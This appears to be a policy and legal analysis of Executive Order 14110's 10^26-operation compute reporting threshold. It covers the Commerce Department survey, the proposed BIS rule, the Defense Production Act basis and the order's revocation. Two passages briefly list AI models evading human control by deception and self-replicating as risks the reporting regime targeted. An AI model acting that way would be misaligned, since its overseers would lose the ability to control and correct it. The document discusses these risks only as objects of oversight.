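# Updatable compute thresholds in US federal AI policy: Executive Order 14110

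## What the order required and why the line stood at 10^26 operations

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 also required companies, through the Commerce Department, to tell the government about the largest AI models they were building. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold the Secretary of Commerce could change. The department surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a standing rule in September 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

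A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, calls the one in Biden's order the first real-world example.

### A total, not a speed

Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. An operation is one calculation on integers or floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use for decimals. A floating-point operation is usually abbreviated as FLOP. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

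Compute is the total number of operations performed, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a common training chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

Some press reports confused total operations with operations per second. CIO Dive, covering the announcement, put the threshold at 10^26 operations "per second", and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* made the same mistake almost a year later. Reaching that speed would take about fifty billion Nvidia H100 chips, so a reader who believed these reports would conclude that the order applied to nobody.

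### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defense. One fell on companies that were developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to. They owed the government, on an ongoing basis, information about:

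- their current and planned training work, including the physical and cyber protections around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters, which are all a thief needs to copy it), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behavior, along with whatever the company had done to meet safety objectives.

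The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons for non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Section 4.2(a) did not require anyone to run such tests, or to stop if the results were bad. Heim and Koessler think the reporting duty would have pushed companies to test anyway, because a company with nothing to report looks irresponsible. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, said it was "totally unclear" what the government would do with an alarming report.

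The order also required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not the owner trained models on it.

### The definition and the trigger

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model mostly by what it can do. The model must be trained on broad data, generally learn by self-supervision (from the data itself, without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling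 powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of vulnerabilities; and evading human control by deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop users from reaching these abilities.

A company's lawyer could do little with this definition because it did not specify what counted as a "high level of performance" or as "easily". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify. The drafters therefore put a numerical threshold in section 4.2(b), which in practice decided who had to report. A company had to report a model above the threshold even if it was harmless, but not a model below it that fully met the definition in section 3(k).

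The two provisions do not fit together exactly. Section 4.2(b) applies to "any model that was trained" with enough compute, while section 4.2(a) covers planned training, so a company would have had to rely on its own forecast before the model existed. The lower threshold for biology, described below, could also cover a specialized model with too few parameters or too narrow a use to meet the definition in section 3(k).

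### The update clause and the default thresholds

Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define, "and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis," the technical conditions that decide which models and computing clusters must be reported. The Secretary first had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but none of them had a veto.

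This update clause left the Secretary a great deal of room. It contains no deadline for the first definition, no formula, and no hint about whether the number should rise or fall. "As needed" leaves the timing to judgment and "on a regular basis" suggests a schedule, but there is no schedule. The clause also covers the whole set of technical conditions, so on its face the Secretary could have dropped compute and used some other measure. Until the Secretary acted, default thresholds applied:

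| What had to be reported | Default threshold | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Total |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | Total |
| A computing cluster in a single datacenter, with networking of over 100 Gbit/s | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Speed |

The cluster test was based on theoretical maximum speed, and the machines had to be "transitively connected", so if A links to B and B to C, then A and C count as connected. A later Commerce Department proposal would have changed the cluster figures. Section 4.2(c) used the same 10^26 and 10^20 figures for reports from cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models.

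### What it takes to reach 10^26

A good estimate of the compute needed to train a typical language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments in its training data). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to correct it.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion tokens:

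6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is a little over a third of the threshold, so Meta did not have to report the model. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. To cross it without making its own model larger, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens.

The cluster threshold fits this arithmetic well. At its theoretical speed, a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training never reaches that speed, and at 40% utilization the run takes about 29 days. The drafters therefore in effect asked for the location of every site that could produce a reportable model in about a month.

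In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates what a training run of 10^26 operations would cost. Clark assumes H100 chips working at 8-bit precision, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second each, at 40% efficiency and a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million. Clark multiplies this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gives $104 million. With older A100s at 60% efficiency and $0.80 an hour, the cost is $119 million without that allowance. These figures cover computing but not salaries. Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, whereas many had spent the $10 million or so needed to reach 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

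### Where the number came from

The order contains no explanation for its threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, had already given that figure as an example of a possible threshold and put the computing cost near or above $100 million.

Officials explained what the threshold was meant to do, but not how they calculated it. CIO Dive quoted a senior administration official as saying that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and calling it a forward-looking step for the next generation of models. Scharre, who attended a briefing before the order's release, similarly recalled an official saying that the threshold would exclude current models but probably cover the next state-of-the-art ones.

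Estimates from the time support this. The research group Epoch estimated that training GPT-4, then the most capable public model, took about a fifth of the threshold, and found that the compute used to train AI models had been doubling every six months. At that pace, a fivefold gap closes in about fourteen months. Developers took somewhat longer to report crossing the threshold publicly. According to Heim and Koessler, none had officially reported a model above it as of July 2024.

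The 10^26 threshold was just above the existing frontier. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator who picks it should believe that no current model has worrying capabilities, even with the refinements developers make after the main training run. The European Union's lower threshold covered GPT-4 and a handful of other models.

### Objections, and the case for a first filter

Almost everyone in the debate, including defenders of compute thresholds, accepts that compute is a "crude proxy" for capability, as Scharre put it. Heim and Koessler attribute this to a chain of imperfect correlations, from compute to a model's error rate, from error rate to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk.

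Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, goes further and calls the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing. Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Such comparisons are limited evidence because training compute also depends on the amount of data, so a small model can still use a lot of compute. But the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute. On that estimate, eighteen months after the order, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26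 operations at the time of the order using a quarter of the compute. Developers can also shift compute from training to answering by letting the model run for longer on each answer, and the order did not count that compute.

Another objection is that the number is arbitrary, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. This seems to me a weak objection to a reporting requirement, which would not have stopped anyone from training such a model. Hooker argues more convincingly that no government using a compute threshold has justified its figure over a higher or lower one, and that a threshold set too high has no practical effect. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would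 combine compute with other measures.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had a more practical worry. He told Henshall that companies might train just below the line, especially if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute while using the same algorithms also cuts capability. That is convincing for large cuts but much less so near the line, where a company that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would lose very little capability. It would fall far behind, though, if it stayed below the line for years while rivals quadrupled their compute annually.

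Creative accounting may be the easier way to avoid the threshold. The order does not specify whether fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, counts toward the total. Heim and Koessler would exclude it because it usually adds about 1% to the compute. They accept, though, that refinements after the main run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The EU chose to include fine-tuning. Regulators would also have had to rely on companies to report their own totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this reliance on self-reporting across jurisdictions.

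Heim and Koessler's main reply to these objections is that compute only has to work as a first filter. It identifies the few models that need closer scrutiny, and tests of what those models can do should then decide which precautions to require. For a first filter, timing matters more than precision. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, and has strong financial reasons to get the estimate right. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that capabilities often become known only after training or even deployment. A government that wants to ask about security during a training run therefore cannot wait for test results.

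The reply works for models that the filter catches by mistake, because the only consequence is some paperwork. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the second stage. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission designate individual models below its threshold. The default thresholds in Biden's order had no equivalent apart from the separate threshold for biology. Heim and Koessler doubt that threshold because specialized biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a great many actors could cross a threshold low enough to matter.

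Any correction therefore had to come through the update clause, and it was not obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because the same capability needs less compute each year. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because more small companies can afford to cross it. Evidence that models above the threshold are harmless would be another reason to raise it. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to weigh these considerations without a formula.

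## How the Commerce Department surveyed companies and proposed a rule

Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo began with a survey, which did not require a new regulation. Her department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, could already compel companies to answer its industrial surveys. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It proposed a standing rule more than seven months later.

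### The January 2024 survey

BIS normally uses such surveys to assess an industry once and write up the result. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, mentions that BIS assessed the AI industry this way in 1994. Companies have to answer the surveys, and those that don't comply may face compulsory legal process, a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The fine would hardly deter a company that can spend $100 million on a training run, but the other penalties might.

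BIS did not disclose who received the survey. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) tracked each of the order's requirements until June 2024 and never found a list of recipients. It therefore marked the reporting duty "in progress", although the White House had declared it complete on 29 January in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

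Officials made the survey sound broader than the order behind it. Raimondo said companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model", but the order's threshold was above nearly every existing model. The order set no safety standard that systems had to meet before release, but Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, told the press that regulators wanted to know systems were safe by then and that "companies need to meet that bar", as the law firm Mintz recorded in *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024).

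The best clues to what the January questionnaire asked come from a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association. In its comments on the later rule, SIIA (2024) asked BIS to revise its questions about general benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, "pauses" in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators in company decisions. SIIA thought the questions overstated that role, since outside evaluators are rarely in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release. It also wanted room for explanatory answers. If these complaints reflect the January questionnaire, BIS was already asking how companies made safety decisions as well as how much compute they used.

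The survey answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, and BIS disclosed none of them when it proposed the rule. It did not say whether anyone had reported a model above 10^26 operations. It cited a public tally by Epoch for the statement that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

### What a company would have had to do

The proposed rule would have required companies to come forward themselves and keep reporting, whereas a survey reaches only the companies BIS already knows about and describes them at one moment. BIS announced the rule on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which called the January survey a "pilot". It published the text two days later in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have added a section 702.7 to Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations,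 the permanent collection of federal agency rules. It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law and their foreign branches, as well as universities and research centers.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a company planned a training run for that August and September that would exceed the threshold.

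1. **Notice.** The company emails BIS by 15 April, because notices are due every quarter and cover the following six months, in this case up to 15 October. It files again in July and October.
2. **Questions.** BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. **Corrections.** If BIS finds the answers incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. BIS can send them back as often as necessary.
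4. **Clarifications.** The company has seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it can request an extension.
5. **Nothing to report.** If the company plans no further large runs or clusters, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters, from January 2026 to July 2027. It can then stop until it has something new to report.

The initial notice needed very little detail. Most of the information would have come from companies' answers to BIS's questions, which BIS could change without amending the rule. The questions had to cover training activities, ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results, and "other information" about safety, reliability or national security, but BIS could also ask about other topics. BIS said that section 4.2(a)(i) of the order mandated the "other information" category, but the order contains only the first three.

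Under quarterly notices, a company could also decide on a training run just after filing one notice and finish it before the next, because a computing cluster at the order's threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month at realistic utilization. BIS would still have learned of the run, but too late to ask about security while it was under way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, proposed that companies report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week (MIRI 2024). It also warned that a fixed calendar might encourage companies to start risky runs right after filing.

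### The proposed thresholds

BIS kept the order's main number and changed several of the conditions around it.

| | Default in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run using more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same figure, but in a separate survey |
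| Cluster networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No such condition |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second, theoretical maximum | More than 10^20, theoretical maximum, "without sparsity" |

BIS did not explain the cluster changes in its notice. The higher networking figure narrowed the category. It would have excluded ordinary datacenters with slower connections but probably few serious AI clusters, because Nvidia's standard links for H100 systems run at 400 Gbit/s. Dropping the single-datacenter condition widened the category, because a company that joined several buildings with fast enough links could no longer treat each building as a separate cluster. But the text still referred to "data center networking", so a company might have disputed whether long-distance links between sites counted.

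The phrase "without sparsity" excludes the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for recent chips that can skip some multiplications by zero. If two of every four weights in a group are zero, these chips can do the same work in about half the time. Ordinary training seldom benefits, because most weights are not zero. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision without sparsity and about 4 × 10^15 with it. A cluster would therefore need roughly 50,000 H100s to reach the proposed threshold, compared with 25,000 if the sparse speed counted. The rule did not specify a numerical precision. At 16 bits, the H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, so the cluster would need about 100,000 chips. However, "theoretical maximum" suggests that companies should use the fastest format the chip offers for training.

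The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, thought the capacity figure might be ten times too high. In a footnote to the institute's comments, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) pointed out that a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second could train a reportable biological model in 1,000 seconds. At 10^19, a run of 10^26 operations would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, which is roughly one quarter. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on why BIS wanted the cluster reports. The order's figure covers sites that could train a reportable model quickly, while 10^19 would also cover sites that would need several months.

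### Counting the operations

Many steps in training multiply two numbers and add the result to a third (D = A × B + C). BIS specified that this counts as two operations, although chips often do it in one instruction and a developer could plausibly count it as one. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token is already based on this count. Without this specification, a company could have halved its reported total. Llama 3.1's, for example, would have dropped from 3.8 × 10^25 operations to 1.9 × 10^25.

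BIS defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". It gave fine-tuning as an example, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training. The order had not said whether fine-tuning counted as training, and Heim and Koessler would have excluded it. But BIS treated "training or training run" as a single term and did not explain how to add up the compute used in several rounds.

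A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's main training and, three months later, another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Under the order, the model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is reportable. Under the proposed rule, it depends on whether the two stages count as one training run. If they count as two, neither crosses the threshold, and a company could avoid reporting by dividing its work into stages. The rule also did not settle whether a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model, originally trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, must count those operations or only the much smaller number it adds.

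A developer may use a great deal of compute to produce synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model, and the model trained on it may be much better as a result. But the model producing the data is not being trained, so on a literal reading that compute does not count toward the threshold. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model generates practice answers and learns from them within the same process.

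Two of the companies' trade groups, SIIA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), asked BIS to adopt the principles for measuring compute that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on since the January survey. CCIA (2024) also wanted a list of activities that did not count as training, and asked whether a company had to keep filing detailed reports on a model that it had already reported and that was still in use. These requests were reasonable, since a company close to 10^26 could not be sure whether it had to report, and BIS could not have compared totals that companies had calculated in different ways.

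### The expected burden and the public comments

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours a quarter. SIIA and CCIA said the work would take far longer, but neither gave its own estimate. Both wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly. In *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports.

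Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, summarizes the leading developers' comments. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting as such. This is some evidence that the burden was tolerable, but both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and a rule would also have bound their competitors.

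OpenAI's request concerns the open-ended questions more than the threshold. BIS wanted to be free to ask about whatever seemed important as the technology changed, while OpenAI wanted to know in advance what it would have to hand over. SIIA's security concerns make OpenAI's position easier to understand. The group objected to sending sensitive material by email, particularly to encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately, since an intruder in the inbox would find both.

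Chaudhry, by contrast, wanted BIS to collect much more. Companies would report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week, and would submit raw red-team data along with anonymized profiles of the testers. Averages alone could look reassuring even if a model gave a few biologists a lot of help, as long as most got little. Chaudhry also proposed a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large groups of advanced chips, which BIS could compare with what developers told it. The registry would have made the rule less dependent on self-reporting, but it would have taken far more work than collecting a quarterly email from at most 15 companies.

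The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of data and AI, criticized the threshold most directly. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), it argued that a model using little compute could be more dangerous than one using a lot, and that BIS should replace "static" compute thresholds with performance thresholds that changed over time. It cited draft guidelines in which the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, recommended judging risk by capabilities.

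Performance is closer than compute to what the government cared about, but it could not have triggered a notice due months before training began. The rule could have added a performance threshold for finished models, to catch dangerous ones trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Center's other complaint, about open-source projects, does not depend on the choice of threshold. When many people have contributed to a model and anyone can download it, questions about who owns and possesses its weights may have no useful answer.

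### How the Secretary could have changed the number

The order told the Secretary to keep the threshold up to date, but calling it static accurately described what happened. Stanford HAI recorded no action under section 4.2(b) by June 2024. In September, BIS was still using the order's 10^26 figure, and it presented its new cluster conditions as "proposed updated collection parameters" open for comment. The conditions never took effect because the department did not finalize the rule before President Trump revoked the order. There is no public sign that Raimondo ever formally replaced the defaults, which seem to have applied for the almost fifteen months the order was in force.

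BIS expected to update the rule's technical conditions. It wrote that more companies would come within the rule as AI advanced, but that the updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities", which implies raising the threshold. MIRI thought the threshold might instead need to be lowered, because better algorithms, fine-tuning, outside tools and longer computation when answering can all make a model more capable without much more training compute. OpenAI's o1 model had just demonstrated the last of these. MIRI still considered training compute the best measure available, and wanted BIS to use the information in companies' reports to revise the threshold regularly.

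Revising the threshold would have become harder once the rule was final. The order required the Secretary to consult four other officials but set out no further procedure. A company might have argued that a new threshold binding the whole industry was effectively a regulation, but the Secretary could at least have tried a quicker route than amending one. The proposed rule wrote 10^26 directly into section 702.7, so changing the number would have required an amendment to the Code of Federal Regulations.

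Section 4559 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code sets the procedure for issuing regulations under the Defense Production Act. The agency must publish a proposed regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for public comment and consider the comments before making the regulation final. It can skip the advance notice in urgent and compelling circumstances, but only for a temporary regulation. BIS allowed the minimum 30 days for comment on its 2024 proposal. It also classified the proposal as a significant regulatory action, which made it subject to White House review. Any important later change would probably have gone through the same review.

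Agreeing on a number, consulting other departments, clearing the text and answering objections take longer than the thirty days. BIS published its proposal more than ten months after the order was signed, and the proposal left the main threshold unchanged. At the rate Epoch had measured, a doubling every six months, the training compute of leading models would more than triple in that time.

BIS could have avoided some of this by drafting the rule differently. The introduction to its proposal described the rule as applying to models that met "technical conditions issued by the Department". If section 702.7 had used similar words, the Secretary could have published the numbers separately and replaced them without amending the section, though this might have prompted a legal challenge. Companies would have been less certain about next year's threshold, but the update clause would have served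 more of its purpose. BIS also still had the power to send another one-off survey, with different criteria, to companies it could identify, and it planned to do so for biological models.

### Foreign customers of cloud providers

The Commerce Department published a parallel proposal on 29 January 2024, three days after the survey, to carry out section 4.2(c) of the order. It covered foreigners who rent computing power from American cloud companies. Providers would have to report any transaction they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. They would also have to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts in certain foreign jurisdictions, a much stronger power than any in the reporting rule for developers.

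Raimondo again described the plan more broadly than the order did. According to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*, she said providers would have to report whenever a foreign customer used their services to train a large language model. The order's default test covered only models that exceeded the 10^26 threshold and were trained on a cluster that met the order's default cluster threshold. A foreign customer willing to wait a few months could have trained the same model on a smaller cluster without meeting the test.

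Section 4.2(c) gave the Secretary a separate power to set these criteria and revise them "as necessary and appropriate", without having to consult the four officials named in section 4.2(b). The draft cloud rule left the technical conditions for the Secretary to determine, which might have made them easier to change than a number written into section 702.7. The two sets of criteria could also diverge. If BIS had finalized its 300 Gbit/s figure for clusters while the cloud default stayed at 100, a datacenter could have counted as a large cluster when a foreign customer rented it, even though its American owner would not have had to report it as one.

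## The legal basis of the threshold and how it was revoked

AI developers' duty to report large training runs came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which allows the President to collect information from industry. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary to use it on AI developers. Congress never passed a separate law requiring the reports. President Trump revoked only Executive Order 14110, not the earlier order.

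### From the statute to the Secretary of Commerce

Section 705 authorizes the President to issue regulations and survey companies to obtain information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or administration of" the act, as quoted by Bullock. The President decides which companies to ask. Legally, the threshold of 10^26 operations was one use of that discretion, so the executive branch could raise, lower or drop it without Congress's permission.

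President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 (2012) delegated many of the act's powers to the heads of federal agencies. BIS ran its industrial surveys under that delegation, so Raimondo could probably have sent AI companies a questionnaire without any new order. Executive Order 14110 required her to collect such information, and set a deadline and default thresholds. Because the delegation is an executive order, a president can change it. In September 2026 Trump amended it to let the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

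### The objection that the DPA is an emergency law

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War to direct military production. Several prominent Republican officials argued that Biden was using it unlawfully to oversee a civilian industry in peacetime. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, made the same case in its comments on the proposed rule. According to Bullock's summary, the group called the DPA an "emergency" statute that presidents should not use outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defense production.

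Concern about using section 705 to collect data from companies predates the executive order. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992, after signing a renewal of the act, that using the section in peacetime to collect data on American industry would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in the country's businesses. In 2021 Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted that using section 705 on AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy", but thought that the section was clearly written and the authority strong.

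Bullock agrees with Baker that nothing in the DPA's text limits section 705 to one-off surveys, or the act as a whole to emergencies or to boosting military output. Congress has also widened the act's definition of "national defense" over the years to include homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock concludes that critics can reasonably call the reporting rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal.

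His argument from past practice is weaker. He points out that presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes other than defense production, for example to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to stop Chinese companies from buying stakes in American semiconductor firms. But neither use involved collecting information under section 705. The second relied on the government's power to review foreign investment, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats as separate from the rest of the act. The one-off surveys that BIS usually ran are also a poor precedent for a reporting duty with no end date.

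The harder legal question is whether the information BIS wanted had enough to do with administering the DPA. BIS said it needed the information partly to decide whether the government should stimulate the models' development, since it expected the armed forces to build advanced AI models into military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software. This is an ordinary use of the DPA, which provides for loans and purchases to expand production. BIS also wanted to ensure that the models would "operate in a safe and reliable manner". This reason fits the act less easily, because the act contains no program for regulating the safety of commercial AI. A court might have accepted questions about computing clusters and the protection of weights more readily than questions about why a company had paused a release.

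No court ever considered the threshold's legal basis. Only a company subject to the reporting duty would have been well placed to sue, and Bullock thought none of the leading developers seemed inclined to.

A bill now in Congress gives Bullock's reading some indirect support. H.R. 7688 would let the President prioritize government contracts only during declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, current law lets the President do this whenever it seems necessary or appropriate for the national defense, subject to findings about scarcity. The bill's sponsors would have little reason to add an emergency requirement if the act already contained one.

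The political objection has continued since Biden's order was revoked, though it now divides less clearly along party lines. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes administrations of both parties for using the law to subsidize favored industries. Trump has used the law to expand mineral and energy production.

### When section 705 expires

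Most of the DPA is temporary. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* exempts a few sections from expiry, but not section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555), which was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress did not extend it in time, and according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the DPA's authority lapsed from October into November 2025. If Biden's order had still been in force, the Secretary would have lacked the statutory power behind it during those weeks.

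Congress has since renewed the act for a few months at a time:

- In November 2025 it extended the act to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
- In December 2025 it used the annual defense authorization act to move the date to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains.
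- In September 2026 it passed a stopgap spending act that appears to have moved the date to 11 December 2026. That is the date in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August text of the extensions. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the act became law 28 days before the fiscal year ended.

In early December 2026, section 705 seems to be days from expiring again. H.R. 7688 would extend it to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. Congress will probably renew the act in some form, as it has done at least 53 times since 1950. Even so, a reporting system that depends on section 705 needs Congress to keep renewing it, although Congress never voted for the system itself.

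### How Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148. The text in the Federal Register (2025) lists 78 orders and memoranda for revocation, including Biden's AI order as entry (ggg). The opening section criticizes diversity programs and border and climate policy but does not discuss AI.

Trump gave a reason three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which describes certain existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". Executive Order 14110 was already out of force by then, and section 5 of the new order refers to it as "the revoked Executive Order 14110". Some later papers credit the new order with the revocation, an understandable mistake because its first section says it "revokes certain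 existing AI policies and directives".

Section 5 required three White House advisers to work with agencies to review the actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where the law allowed. If they could not finish immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. A company still subject to a reporting duty left over from Biden's order would have had a good case for requesting an exemption.

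In a memorandum on 20 January, Trump also ordered agencies not to propose or issue any rule until an official he had appointed had reviewed and approved it. Even if he had left Biden's order in place, BIS could not have finished the reporting rule without that approval.

The order lasted 448 days. BIS took 317 of them to propose the rule and allowed 30 for comments. The remaining 101 days before the revocation were not much time to answer the comments and get a final text through White House review, especially since the election fell in that period.

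If BIS had rushed out a rule in those 101 days, a later administration might have been worse off. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules from the last months of the previous administration by simple majorities, with the President's signature. The agency then cannot issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law. Republicans controlled both houses in January 2025. Because BIS never finalized the rule, a future Secretary can still try again.

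### What remained after the revocation

The proposed rule never had legal force. BIS does not seem to have announced whether it formally withdrew the text, or what the review under Executive Order 14179 concluded about the January 2024 survey. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 ended its instruction to collect information on an ongoing basis. The revocation did not cancel the companies' duty to answer the questionnaire they had already received, because that duty came from section 705 itself, but their answers would have been about a year old by then.

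Executive Order 14148 states that it does not impair "the authority granted by law" to any agency. It also left Obama's delegation in place. While section 705 remains in force, a later administration could therefore do any of the following without a new law:

- **Send another survey.** BIS could choose the companies and the questions, with or without a compute threshold. It still runs surveys of this kind. In November 2026 Newsroom America carried the announcement of one covering about 500 organizations involved in additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).
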